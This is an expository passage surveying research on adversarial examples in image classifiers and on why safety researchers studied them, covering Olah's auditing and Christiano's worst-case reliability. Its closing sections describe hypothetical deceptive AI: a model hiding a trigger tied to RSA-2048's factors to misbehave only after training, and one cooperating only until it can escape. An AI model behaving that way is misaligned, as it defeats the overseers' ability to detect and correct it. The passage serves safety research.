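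Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how much computing power it would take to close the gap. They trained hundreds of networks, varying their size and the amount and quality of the data, and fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off at around 90% even with unlimited perfect data. For pictures 32 pixels wide, reaching the human level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024. This estimate is extrapolated from much smaller experiments and assumes that training methods stay the same.

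## Why do adversarial examples exist?

Researchers could build and test defences without knowing why the attacks worked, but the cause affects how hard the attacks are to prevent. Better training should remove adversarial examples if they come from flaws in particular networks, such as overfitting, but if they come from real regularities in photographs, a more accurate network may be just as easy to fool.

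Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about weighted sums explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but leaves much unexplained. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues pointed out that some adversarial examples violate the straight-line approximation, and that less linear networks were no more robust. Researchers have proposed several other explanations and run experiments on them. One uses superposition, the circuits researchers' idea that a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

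### Mistakes under random noise

Image classifiers also mislabel pictures with random noise added, which surprises nobody. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that adversarial examples follow from these ordinary mistakes. Take a linear classifier, which has a flat boundary between labels, and a picture that it labels correctly. Suppose that Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel value causes an error with probability $\mu$. The distance from the picture to the nearest error is then

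$$d = -\sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the bell-curve function from randomized smoothing. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $d$ is about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy lies $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.54$ away from the original. A classifier that fails on one noisy copy in a hundred therefore has an error more than 20 times closer than the typical copy. The gap is so large because random noise spreads over thousands of directions, nearly all of them irrelevant to the boundary, while an attacker moves straight towards it.

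Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, using PGD to find nearby errors. For most images, the distance to the error PGD found was close to the prediction. In one example, a classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at $\sigma = 0.08$. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong label found an "indri" (a lemur) at 0.024.

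For pictures that are already noisy, the link between errors in noise and nearby errors is a theorem. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ causes errors with probability $\mu$ below one half, then for any network at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The median distance equals this bound when the boundary is flat. Training results also support the link. Adversarial training reduced errors in noise, and training on noisy pictures made networks somewhat harder to attack. Several defences that had only hidden the gradient did no better in noise than an undefended network, so a simple noise test would have shown that they were ineffective. The exception was Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which resisted small changes without improving in noise.

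Ilyas and colleagues objected that this account doesn't explain why networks fail in noise in the first place. Kindermans and Staats (2022) found another reason for caution in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, using an artificial visual task with a known true boundary and enough training data to approximate an unlimited supply. Ordinary test errors lay near the true boundary, on pictures that people also found difficult, while adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When they allowed only altered pictures that the task itself could have produced, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and training with noise had a similar effect. Adversarial errors are therefore not just nearby ordinary test errors, and on this task most of them were on pictures unlike any the network would normally receive.

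### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to patterns in the images themselves. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it will use any pattern that predicts the label, including faint ones people never notice. The forum essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes this as gradient descent being "too smart" rather than "too dumb".

They defined a feature more broadly than the circuits researchers did, as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

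$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is a robust feature if it still agrees after an attacker has made the most damaging change allowed:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y \, f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is a useful, non-robust feature.

Suppose that dogs and cats differ in two patterns. The strong pattern averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. The faint pattern averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but with a standard deviation of 0.05. Guessing from the sign of the strong pattern is right 84% of the time, and guessing from the faint one is right 98% of the time, so a network trained for accuracy will favour the faint pattern. If an attacker can shift either pattern by 0.2 towards the wrong class, guessing from the strong one is still right 79% of the time, but guessing from the faint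 one is right only 2% of the time.

For linear features, Gabriel Goh worked out the attacker's gain exactly in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). Let $f(x) = a \cdot x / s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of $a \cdot x$ over the data, and let the attacker make changes of length up to $\epsilon$ in the $\|\cdot\|_2$ norm. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] - \epsilon \, \frac{\|a\|_2}{s}$$

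A feature is fragile when it varies little from picture to picture, because even a small change to it is then large relative to its usual variation.

Goh looked for useful but fragile features among the main linear patterns that separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10 and found none. Fine-grained patterns were fragile but not very useful. He could construct a useful, fragile feature by adding up many weak ones, or by mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The second method shows that the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature is too loose, because the mixture meets the definition although its fragile part predicts nothing.

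### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

The main experiment tests whether adversarial changes contain anything true about the labels:

1. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture they chose a new label $t$ and used PGD to make a change of length at most 0.5, in the $\|\cdot\|_2$ norm, that pushed the classifier towards $t$.
3. They stored the altered picture with the label $t$. To a person, the collection simply looks mislabelled.
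4. They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

With $t$ chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the new network scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for a network trained on the original data.

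In another version, $t$ was always the next label on the list, so every dog was labelled "frog" and every cat "deer". A network that learned from the visible animals would classify test dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the nine classes, so it must have learned something from the tiny changes that also holds for ordinary photographs. This version also addresses Goh's worry about mixed features. An attack on such a feature would flip only its useless part, so the new network would learn to link the useful part with the wrong label and would misclassify the test images.

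Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the fragile features. For each photograph, they started from an unrelated one and altered it until the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same activations for both. The new pictures should contain mostly what a robust network uses. Ordinary training on them, with no attacks involved, produced a partly robust network:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered test pictures | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
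|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The second row is hard to explain if vulnerability comes only from the network's design or the training method, since neither changed. However, at the larger limit, training on the rebuilt pictures gives less than half the robustness of adversarial training.

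This account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the patterns are in the data, separately trained networks will tend to pick up the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the "next label" collection and found that the designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original attacks.

### The replies in Distill

In August 2019 Distill published six comments on the paper, with responses from its authors. Olah organized the discussion with Ludwig Schubert, his co-author on feature visualization. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first, but independently rebuilt the mislabelled-picture experiments and got them to work. None of the commenters reported a failed replication.

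Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether an attack might add faint traces of ordinary, robust features, such as a little blue sky when the target is "airplane". He trained a linear classifier on the mislabelled collections using only features that he could prove were robust. With random labels it scored 23.5% on CIFAR-10, so some of the original result came from leakage. The leaked share could be about a quarter, based on the total accuracy of 88% that Goh used, or more than a third, based on the 63.3% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. With the "next label" version the linear classifier scored 6.8%, worse than guessing, so the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues reported for that version is the more reliable result.

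Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing. He searched for a change that fooled one network $f$ while ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, still gave the right label $y$:

$$\min_{\delta} \; L(f, x+\delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x+\delta, y)$$

Nakkiran's attack, which changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, fooled the original network 98.6% of the time. Its examples made a freshly trained network give the same wrong label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelled-picture experiment with these examples, the new network classified 2.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly. A network trained on PGD examples classified 23.7% correctly and gave 40.4% the shifted label, the one that training had paired with their visible content.

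Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features, by any sensible definition. Each picture was all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can solve the task and withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. But after a standard network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on nearly every test picture. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. Memorizing wrong labels can apparently cause adversarial examples by itself.

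Wallace (2019) obtained a similar transfer with unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled, and argued in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the original experiment was a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this was close to their own hypothesis. If a network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network trained on such errors will learn the same association, which is often correct on real photographs. Wallace's result makes the original finding less strange, because the labels in the original experiment were also a network's mistakes, made on the altered pictures.

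Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues responded that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the bugs would not be enough. They also thought that Nakkiran's experiment strengthened the link between useful features and transfer, because the examples that did not transfer were also the ones from which models learned nothing useful. This interpretation seems right. The exchange left little support for the view that either bugs or useful features alone account for all adversarial examples.

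Later papers disagree about how real non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a harder test, arguing that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, so they may be less alien than they seem. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit the blind spots of one particular set of weights.

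### Robust networks are easier to read

If a network relies on patterns that people cannot see, a picture that people can read must leave out part of what the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues stated this conclusion, and it matters for feature visualization, which uses random shifts and frequency penalties to remove fine patterns. Some of those patterns may be noise from the optimizer, but others may be what the neuron uses.

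Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tried changing the network instead of the visualization method. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 by looking at $R(x)$, the list of activations in the second-to-last layer. Starting from one photograph $x_1$, they looked for a change that would match the activations of a quite different photograph $x_2$:

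$$\min_{\delta} \; \|R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

With the ordinary network, it was easy to change $x_1$ until its last-layer representation nearly matched that of $x_2$. The result still looked almost exactly like $x_1$, and a person would see nothing in common between it and $x_2$. With the robust network, the picture had to change a lot, and it ended up resembling $x_2$. This worked even for photographs of things that were not among the training classes.

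They then made feature visualizations by plain gradient ascent, without the usual regularization techniques. The ordinary network produced the familiar meaningless patterns, but the robust network produced recognizable ones, and each neuron gave the same kind of pattern from different starting images. Stopping the ascent early added stripes or red limbs to an existing photograph. By contrast, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had found that neurons in the corresponding layer of InceptionV1 did not seem to represent particularly meaningful ideas, even with all of those techniques.

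Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues argued that adversarial training forces a network to ignore changes that people also ignore, which pushes it towards features that people use. The evidence is mostly pictures that readers have to judge for themselves. Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment with crowd workers partly supports the argument, since synthetic images helped people more when the network was robust. Researchers who study a robust network because it is easier to interpret learn about that network, not about the more accurate one that somebody might deploy.

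### Three features in two neurons

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in networks small enough to analyse completely, and noticed that it made those networks easier to attack with adversarial examples.

The input to the toy model is a list $x$ of $n$ feature strengths, each of which is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity. The network squeezes the list into $m$ neurons, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover it:

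$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max\big(0, \; W^\top h + b\big)$$

Training minimizes the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$. Column $W_i$ of the weights is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$. Written out for one feature, the recovered value is

$$x'_i = \max\Big(0, \; \sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big)$$

When a model has more features than neurons, some of the products $W_i \cdot W_j$ between different features must be nonzero, and each nonzero product lets feature $j$ interfere with feature $i$.

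Three features fit into two neurons if their directions point to the corners of a triangle:

$$W_1 = (1, 0), \quad W_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad W_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of any two feature vectors is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, so with $b = 0$ the network recovers the first feature as $x'_1 = \max(0, x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_3)$. It reconstructs the input $(1, 0, 0)$ exactly, because the cut-off at zero removes the interference with the other two features. The same is true when either of the others occurs alone. If features rarely occur together, the network has stored a third feature with almost no added error.

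Now let an attacker change the input $(1, 0, 0)$ by a total length of 0.1. If the first feature had a neuron to itself, the attacker could do no better than lower $x_1$ to 0.9, and $x'_1$ would fall by 0.1. In the triangle, the attacker can lower $x_1$ by 0.082 and raise $x_2$ and $x_3$ by 0.041 each. This change also has length 0.1, but $x'_1$ falls to about 0.878, a drop of 0.122. In general, overlap multiplies the damage to feature $i$ by

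$$\sqrt{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $j = i$ contributes 1. If all $n$ features have length one and spread evenly over $m$ neurons, this equals $\sqrt{n/m}$. That is 1.22 for the triangle and about 2.2 for 100 features in 20 neurons. Ordinary inputs seldom reveal the weakness because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many of them slightly, all in the harmful direction.

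Elhage and colleagues made features sparser, which led the network to store more of them, and measured how much more damage an attack did than in a network without superposition. This vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features stored per neuron, which they measured as $\|W\|_F^2 / m$, the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of neurons. They were hesitant about what this meant for real networks, because some good theories of adversarial examples did not need superposition.

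### From toy models to an image classifier

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea further using toy models with 100 features and 20 neurons. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for one unexplained dip where the network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

Adversarial training in turn reduced the number of features per neuron at a given sparsity, and features in an ordinary model overlapped about twice as much on average as those in a robust one. The robust models often resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter too.

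Nobody can list the true features of a real classifier, so Gorton and Lewis had to measure superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet18 models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to withstand attacks of different strengths. At the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust models more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer that packs in more features is harder to approximate as a sum of a few of them.

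They wrote that they could think of no other change that would lower the error. But a robust network's activations may vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however the network stored its features. Adversarial training may also make the network discard fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect. Superposition would then fall because the network had fewer features to store, and the robustness would come from discarding the fragile ones.

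Gorton and Lewis also found that, in the last group of layers, ordinary pictures activated about 126 of the autoencoder's features on average, while pictures attacked with PGD activated about 351. The one-step attack barely changed the count, which was about 128. The difference fits the idea that multi-step attacks exploit interference, but the autoencoders may also respond to unfamiliar activations by using more features.

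*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) takes a similar view and also relies on toy models and public datasets. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they tested only one direction of the relationship in a real classifier. They changed robustness and saw the measure of superposition change, but had no method for changing superposition to see whether robustness would change.

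### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these accounts explain different things. Ford and colleagues link an image's distance from the nearest error to the error rate in noise, and that link can hold whatever causes the errors. Ilyas and colleagues expected noise to damage fragile features most, which would explain why training on noisy pictures makes a network harder to attack. Bugs and fragile features can both produce adversarial examples, and Nakkiran found examples of each kind for the same CIFAR-10 classifier. His black-and-white task showed that overfitting can also be a cause.

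Superposition cannot explain every adversarial example either. A linear classifier has no hidden layer in which to store overlapping features, yet Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum is easy to attack, and so is any classifier that uses the faint pattern in the dog-and-cat example. Gorton and Lewis took seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause, but did not rule out others. If it is the main cause, a network made robust by no longer overlapping its features can store fewer of them. That would fit the larger networks and lower accuracy on ordinary images that came with adversarial training.

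The two accounts disagree about what an adversarial change contains. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the pixel changes that make a classifier label a dog as a frog contain faint patterns that are more common in real photographs of frogs. On the superposition account, many of these patterns may be unrelated to frogs and affect the label only because the network stores them in directions that overlap with its frog features. Gorton and Lewis attributed the mislabelled-picture result to attacks containing mixtures of useful features that interfere with the target.

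Researchers could test whether superposition or fragile features better explain adversarial examples by breaking an attack into the features it activates and checking how often each one appears in unaltered photographs of the target class. They could also repeat the mislabelled-picture experiment with pairs of networks that learned the same features but overlapped them differently. If the second network learned just as much, the information would have to be in the pictures, but if it learned much less, the overlaps would be the better explanation. A more direct test would widen a classifier's layers while keeping its data and features fixed. The superposition account predicts that attacks would become harder, while the fragile-features account predicts little change. Keeping the features fixed would be difficult because a wider network normally learns new ones.

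## What did safety researchers hope to learn from image classifiers?

InceptionV1 was not dangerous, so studying how it works helps AI safety only if the lessons apply to far more capable systems. A few researchers wrote down which lessons they expected to carry over, mostly in forum posts and essays from 2018 and 2019. Irving's slides *Safety at OpenAI* (2019) list a safety team for each kind of image work, with Clarity working on interpretability and Robustness on robustness. Olah, who led Clarity, and Paul Christiano, another safety researcher at OpenAI, gave the fullest reasons.

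### Reading a network before releasing it

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, discussed Olah's reasons with him at length and wrote them up in a forum post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across the full range of tasks.) Hubinger warned that the account was his own interpretation. Olah called it "pretty accurate" in the comments, but said that anything new in it came more from the circle of researchers around Distill than from him.

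Olah put auditing first. Before releasing a system, its developers would use every interpretability tool they had to check what it had learned. If it had learned something dangerous, they would throw it away and train another. The Clarity team practised on image classifiers with an "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly altered a network and another had to find the change by looking inside it. Researchers later played versions of this game with language models.

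Hubinger limited the argument to systems that are not trying to deceive the people inspecting them. An image classifier cannot try to do anything, so success in the game is evidence about this easier case. The closest example of a deceptive classifier is the network that Geirhos and colleagues rewired to show doughnuts in place of feathers, though the researchers did the hiding. The network fooled one of the main tools an auditor would have used in 2019.

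Olah's second hope was that researchers would design networks deliberately. They mostly tried many changes to a network and kept whatever scored best. With good enough tools, they could work out why a network succeeded or failed and change it accordingly. Olah thought this would also change what people considered normal. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not worry about a bigger one, but after watching an engineer analyse the loads, they would notice when nobody had done so.

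Olah's experience with InceptionV1 was discouraging on this point. His team found a cluster of neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature, all of which form in one place in the network, and concluded that adding neurons there might be especially useful. Olah said in the comments that someone else meanwhile added many new layers at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results. The best success he could name was the work on checkerboard patterns, which he said helped more with getting networks to do what people intended than with raising benchmark scores.

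Olah and his co-authors had suggested in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that interpretability might also let people give feedback on how a network reached its answer, much as a teacher asks students to show their work. Ordinary feedback rewards the right output, even if the network produced it for a bad reason that only matters later. The article also warned that training a network to look right in the interpretability interface might teach it to fool the people using it. Hubinger suggested comparing the concepts used by successive versions of a network during training, a technique the Clarity team was working on under the name "model diffing".

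Neither the post nor Olah's comments mention an experiment in which anyone trained a classifier this way. Wei Dai, a commenter, thought that reading a network and correcting it a little at a time amounted to "programming by nudging", which seemed to him a very inefficient way to write a program.

### Microscopes instead of agents

Olah complained that the safety community seemed to have accepted that somebody had to build agents, despite the dangers. He proposed another way to use machine learning, which Nick Cammarata of the circuits team named "microscope AI". Developers would train a model to predict data and never let it act. They would then use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and people would use that knowledge to decide what to do.

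Olah liked to explain the difference with Google Translate, which gives its users translations. A microscope version would instead be valuable for showing them the knowledge of languages stored inside the network, and its output would hardly matter.

Olah thought reinforcement-learning agents could have a much wider range of accidents than networks trained in other ways. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, argued more specifically that a microscope might be safe because it does not model the effects of its outputs, so it cannot choose an output to manipulate someone. A third commenter, Ofer, pointed out that people have to train a microscope too. A network trained to predict the next word looks a lot like a system rewarded for useful answers, and people decide only afterwards to read it instead of asking it questions. The safety of the plan therefore depends on the training as well as the use,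 and Byrnes agreed that it was an open question whether a safe training procedure existed.

Image classifiers were natural test cases because they already resemble microscopes, meaning models that people study to gain knowledge rather than deploy as agents. Olah remarked that studying ImageNet networks had taught him more than he ever needed to know about telling dog breeds apart. The high-low frequency detectors are a better example, since they revealed a cue for finding object edges that the researchers had not thought of. Neither discovery is useful enough to persuade a company to give up agents.

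Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post about a year later, proposed the game of Go as a harder test. Programs stronger than AlphaGo, the first to beat the world's best players, were freely available by then, and human players had learned a good deal from their moves and their estimates of who was winning. But Filan knew of no new idea about Go that anyone had obtained by examining the inside of such a program, though he allowed that perhaps nobody had tried hard enough. People did not even know whether the programs had learned the theory that mathematicians have worked out for the late endgame.

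Olah agreed that agents would probably outcompete microscopes, and he placed most of his hope in his other three routes. He thought microscopes might still have a chance if the machine learning community changed direction, or if the leading group of AI developers had a long enough lead over its rivals to wait.

### Would stronger networks be easier to read?

All of this depends on people being able to understand systems much more capable than InceptionV1. Olah guessed that interpretability would have two peaks as models became more capable. Very simple models, such as a weighted sum of a few inputs, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled ones instead. As networks improve, their concepts become crisper, and Olah expected this to continue until they performed at about human level. Beyond that,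 the concepts might stay crisp but become increasingly hard for people to understand.

Olah's evidence was that InceptionV1 seemed more interpretable than AlexNet, an older, weaker classifier. Zimmermann and colleagues later found that larger networks were no easier to interpret, which is evidence against that trend continuing. However, they tested single units, while Olah's claim was about concepts, which a network may spread over many units. Filan made a related objection in his review. People easily understand many of one another's concepts, yet neuroscientists cannot recover most of them from the wiring of a brain. Researchers may likewise be unable to find the concepts a strong AI uses, even if those concepts are familiar.

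Hubinger thought the final decline in interpretability might come only from assuming that people would work unaided. If AI systems helped them, interpretability might keep improving, or at least plateau at a high level. This help would make alien concepts easier to understand, but only if people could trust the AI systems.

Olah's more ambitious idea was that researchers could turn a neural network back into code, much as a programmer recovers source code from a compiled program. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines, but a person could read it. When Wei Dai asked how faithful the code would have to be, Olah's colleague Goh answered that it should be able to replace the original network with no loss of accuracy. He said the team was making progress on a vision model. This standard is demanding, and meeting it would settle many arguments about whether an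 explanation left something out. The hand-written curve detectors did not meet it because they did not handle colour and texture as the trained ones did.

In the comments, Olah listed the usual reasons for thinking that success with vision would not generalize. Other systems might have no visual features, or might have memory, plan ahead, learn by reward, process language or be enormous. He found this concern reasonable, more so for some differences than others. But he replied that in 2013 nobody expected so much progress on vision networks, and many people thought it impossible. He thought critics would misjudge how hard the problem was if they moved the goal after each success. This is a fair reason not to dismiss the work early, though the earlier success is little evidence of which listed differences would matter. Olah also wrote that aesthetics probably motivated him more than optimism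 did.

### If understanding helps everyone

An interpretability tool that improves networks also speeds up AI development, which some safety researchers wanted to slow down. Olah thought that if deliberate design could beat automated trial and error, capabilities would advance faster, but the field would also switch to building systems that people understood. Otherwise, he thought, interpretability would bring neither that benefit nor much harm, and auditing would still be useful.

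Raemon, a commenter, was wary of such a neat argument. He imagined a world where opaque networks could not reach general intelligence, but partly understood ones could and were still unsafe. Hubinger replied that evolution had produced intelligence by blind search, so opaque methods could probably do it too. Olah added that trial and error was still so far ahead of interpretability that he expected safety benefits well before any acceleration of AI progress. He said he would be more cautious if he saw interpretability already speeding up that progress.

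Olah asked respected machine learning researchers what would make them care about interpretability, and nearly all said they wanted it to help them improve their models. He still wanted to recruit the rest of the field, even though that would mean using interpretability to improve models, which worried Raemon. He had founded Distill partly so that researchers could get academic credit for explaining a network instead of beating a record. He also hoped to attract neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study complicated connections one at a time.

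### The worst case

Christiano's reasons begin with behaviour and turn to interpretability later. In February 2018, he argued that a powerful system might do irreversible damage very quickly, so good average performance would not make it safe. He wanted assurance that it would never fail too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs or with small probability. If researchers could not provide this, he thought, it would call into question whether anyone could align systems built with ordinary machine learning.

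In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler, who later tested the idea on text, explained where this fits in Christiano's picture of the alignment problem. One part is judging a system's actions well enough to give it a good training signal. The other is preventing rare catastrophes even when the signal is good.

Christiano distinguished benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system encounters something new and behaves erratically or incompetently, perhaps in a way that helps an attacker. In a malign failure, it still behaves competently but pursues a goal that nobody intended. He didn't think it was necessary or possible to eliminate every benign failure in the worst case. Malign failures worried him more, and he thought they might be rarer and possible to prevent. He acknowledged that the distinction can be unclear.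 If a system searches for the plan that best satisfies its guess about what a person wants, a small error in the guess makes the whole search work against that person.

By this definition, every error that image classifiers make is a benign failure, including the panda labelled "gibbon". Christiano was interested in these networks for the methods people had developed on them. He named adversarial training, verification and transparency, and gave two papers as examples of each. Five of the six are about image classifiers, including Goodfellow and colleagues' gradient sign paper, Raghunathan and colleagues' certificates and *Feature Visualization*. The sixth describes a program that checks properties of neural networks. The next year, DeepMind (2019) similarly listed adversarial testing, robust learning and formal verification as ways to find and remove bugs in learned models.

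In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe, and the system trains on those inputs. Christiano mainly worried that the adversary would always miss some failures. He imagined that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. An adversary that searched for a month would find about 20 failures, and one with a thousand times as much computing power would find only about ten more. Once many copies of the system were in use around the world, they could run into the failures the adversary had missed. He suggested helping the adversary with interpretability tools, or letting it alter some of the network's internal activations directly instead of having to construct an input.

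**Verification** aims to prove that no input causes the system to behave badly. For image classifiers, bad behavior is easy to define as a change in the label when the image changes by less than some radius. Nobody can write down a comparable rule for what counts as a catastrophe in the world. Christiano suggested, among other things, using a slow but trustworthy model of a human overseer as the rule, and verifying that a fast model never does anything the slow one would reject.

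Christiano illustrated the case for transparency with aliens who evolve humans in a simulation to get mathematicians. The humans solve every problem they are given, so the aliens find nothing wrong when they test their behaviour. If the aliens could read minds, they might find that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently if they saw a way out.

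He also argued that malign failures should be easier to find than benign ones. A network gets its intelligence from training, so any part that can do something clever must already have been active on the training data. Inspectors can therefore study what the network does on data they have, without imagining every possible input. But he warned against training away whatever the tools reveal, because after many rounds only the failures people can't understand would remain. He thought a team that was at all unsure of its methods should treat the discovery of a malign failure as a near miss and rethink the project.

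All three techniques rely on an overseer who can recognize a catastrophic action. Christiano hoped to provide one through amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of AI systems and can therefore judge better than any one of those systems. He thought safety researchers had been extremely pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined systems far smarter than their overseers. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR.AI, says instead that the safety community had often assumed robustness would come naturally with capability.

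### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah accepted that the three techniques would remove some failures but doubted that they could give guarantees. An adversary has to find every way the system could fail, because a single missed failure could cause a disaster. There is no good specification to verify a system against. If verification only checks one model against another, it has to query the overseer's model far more often than training does, which might take an enormous amount of computation.

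Christiano replied that the overseer's model takes only somewhat more computation to run than the system itself. He also thought that the number of checks might not be so large. If nearly any network can satisfy the safety property, and learning the task takes almost all the network's capacity, then checking the property need not add much computation to training. Shah agreed that this was not a clear obstruction.

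The results for image classifiers give some reason to doubt this answer. Keeping a classifier correct under small changes to an image was harder than it sounds. Mądry and colleagues needed larger networks to do it, and still lost accuracy on ordinary photographs. A rule such as "do nothing catastrophic" might be easier, because a system can satisfy it by doing nothing when in doubt, but no experiment on photographs had shown this.

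Shah objected that people could not be sure their transparency tools showed every way a system might fail. He also took Christiano to be assuming that networks behave stupidly on inputs unlike their training data. Christiano replied that a network could behave intelligently on new inputs, but the parts that made it intelligent must have been useful during training, or training would not have produced them. Shah accepted this clarification but did not withdraw his objection about the tools.

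### Failures that nobody can write down

Adversarial training can only use inputs that the adversary can produce. Hubinger addressed this problem in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), which came out of work he did at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance. The model must always behave "acceptably", a term he took from Christiano. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting.

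Suppose a system aims to behave well during training and badly afterwards. Hubinger repeated Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a very large number published as a challenge to codebreakers, whose two prime factors nobody had found. The system could misbehave only when its input contains those primes. It could check them with one multiplication, but an adversary looking for inputs that trigger misbehavior during training would have to factor the number to produce one. Training would never reveal the problem, and somebody might one day publish the factors. The date would be a simpler signal, if the training text stops at a known point.

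Christiano's remedy was to let the adversary describe an input without producing it. Hubinger called such a description a pseudo-input, and "any text that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is an example. If $\alpha$ is a description and $x$ an input that the model $M$ meets in use, he approximated the risk as

$$P(M \text{ fails}) \approx \max_{\alpha} \; P\big(x \text{ fits } \alpha\big) \cdot P\big(M \text{ fails on } x \mid x \text{ fits } \alpha\big)$$

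Multiplying the chance that an input fits a description by the chance that the model fails on such inputs gives a number no larger than the total risk of failure, and equal to it when the description covers every failure. If a description fits one input in 10,000 and the model fails on 90% of those, the product is 0.009%, or about 90 failures in a million uses. Training would then penalize the model according to this estimate.

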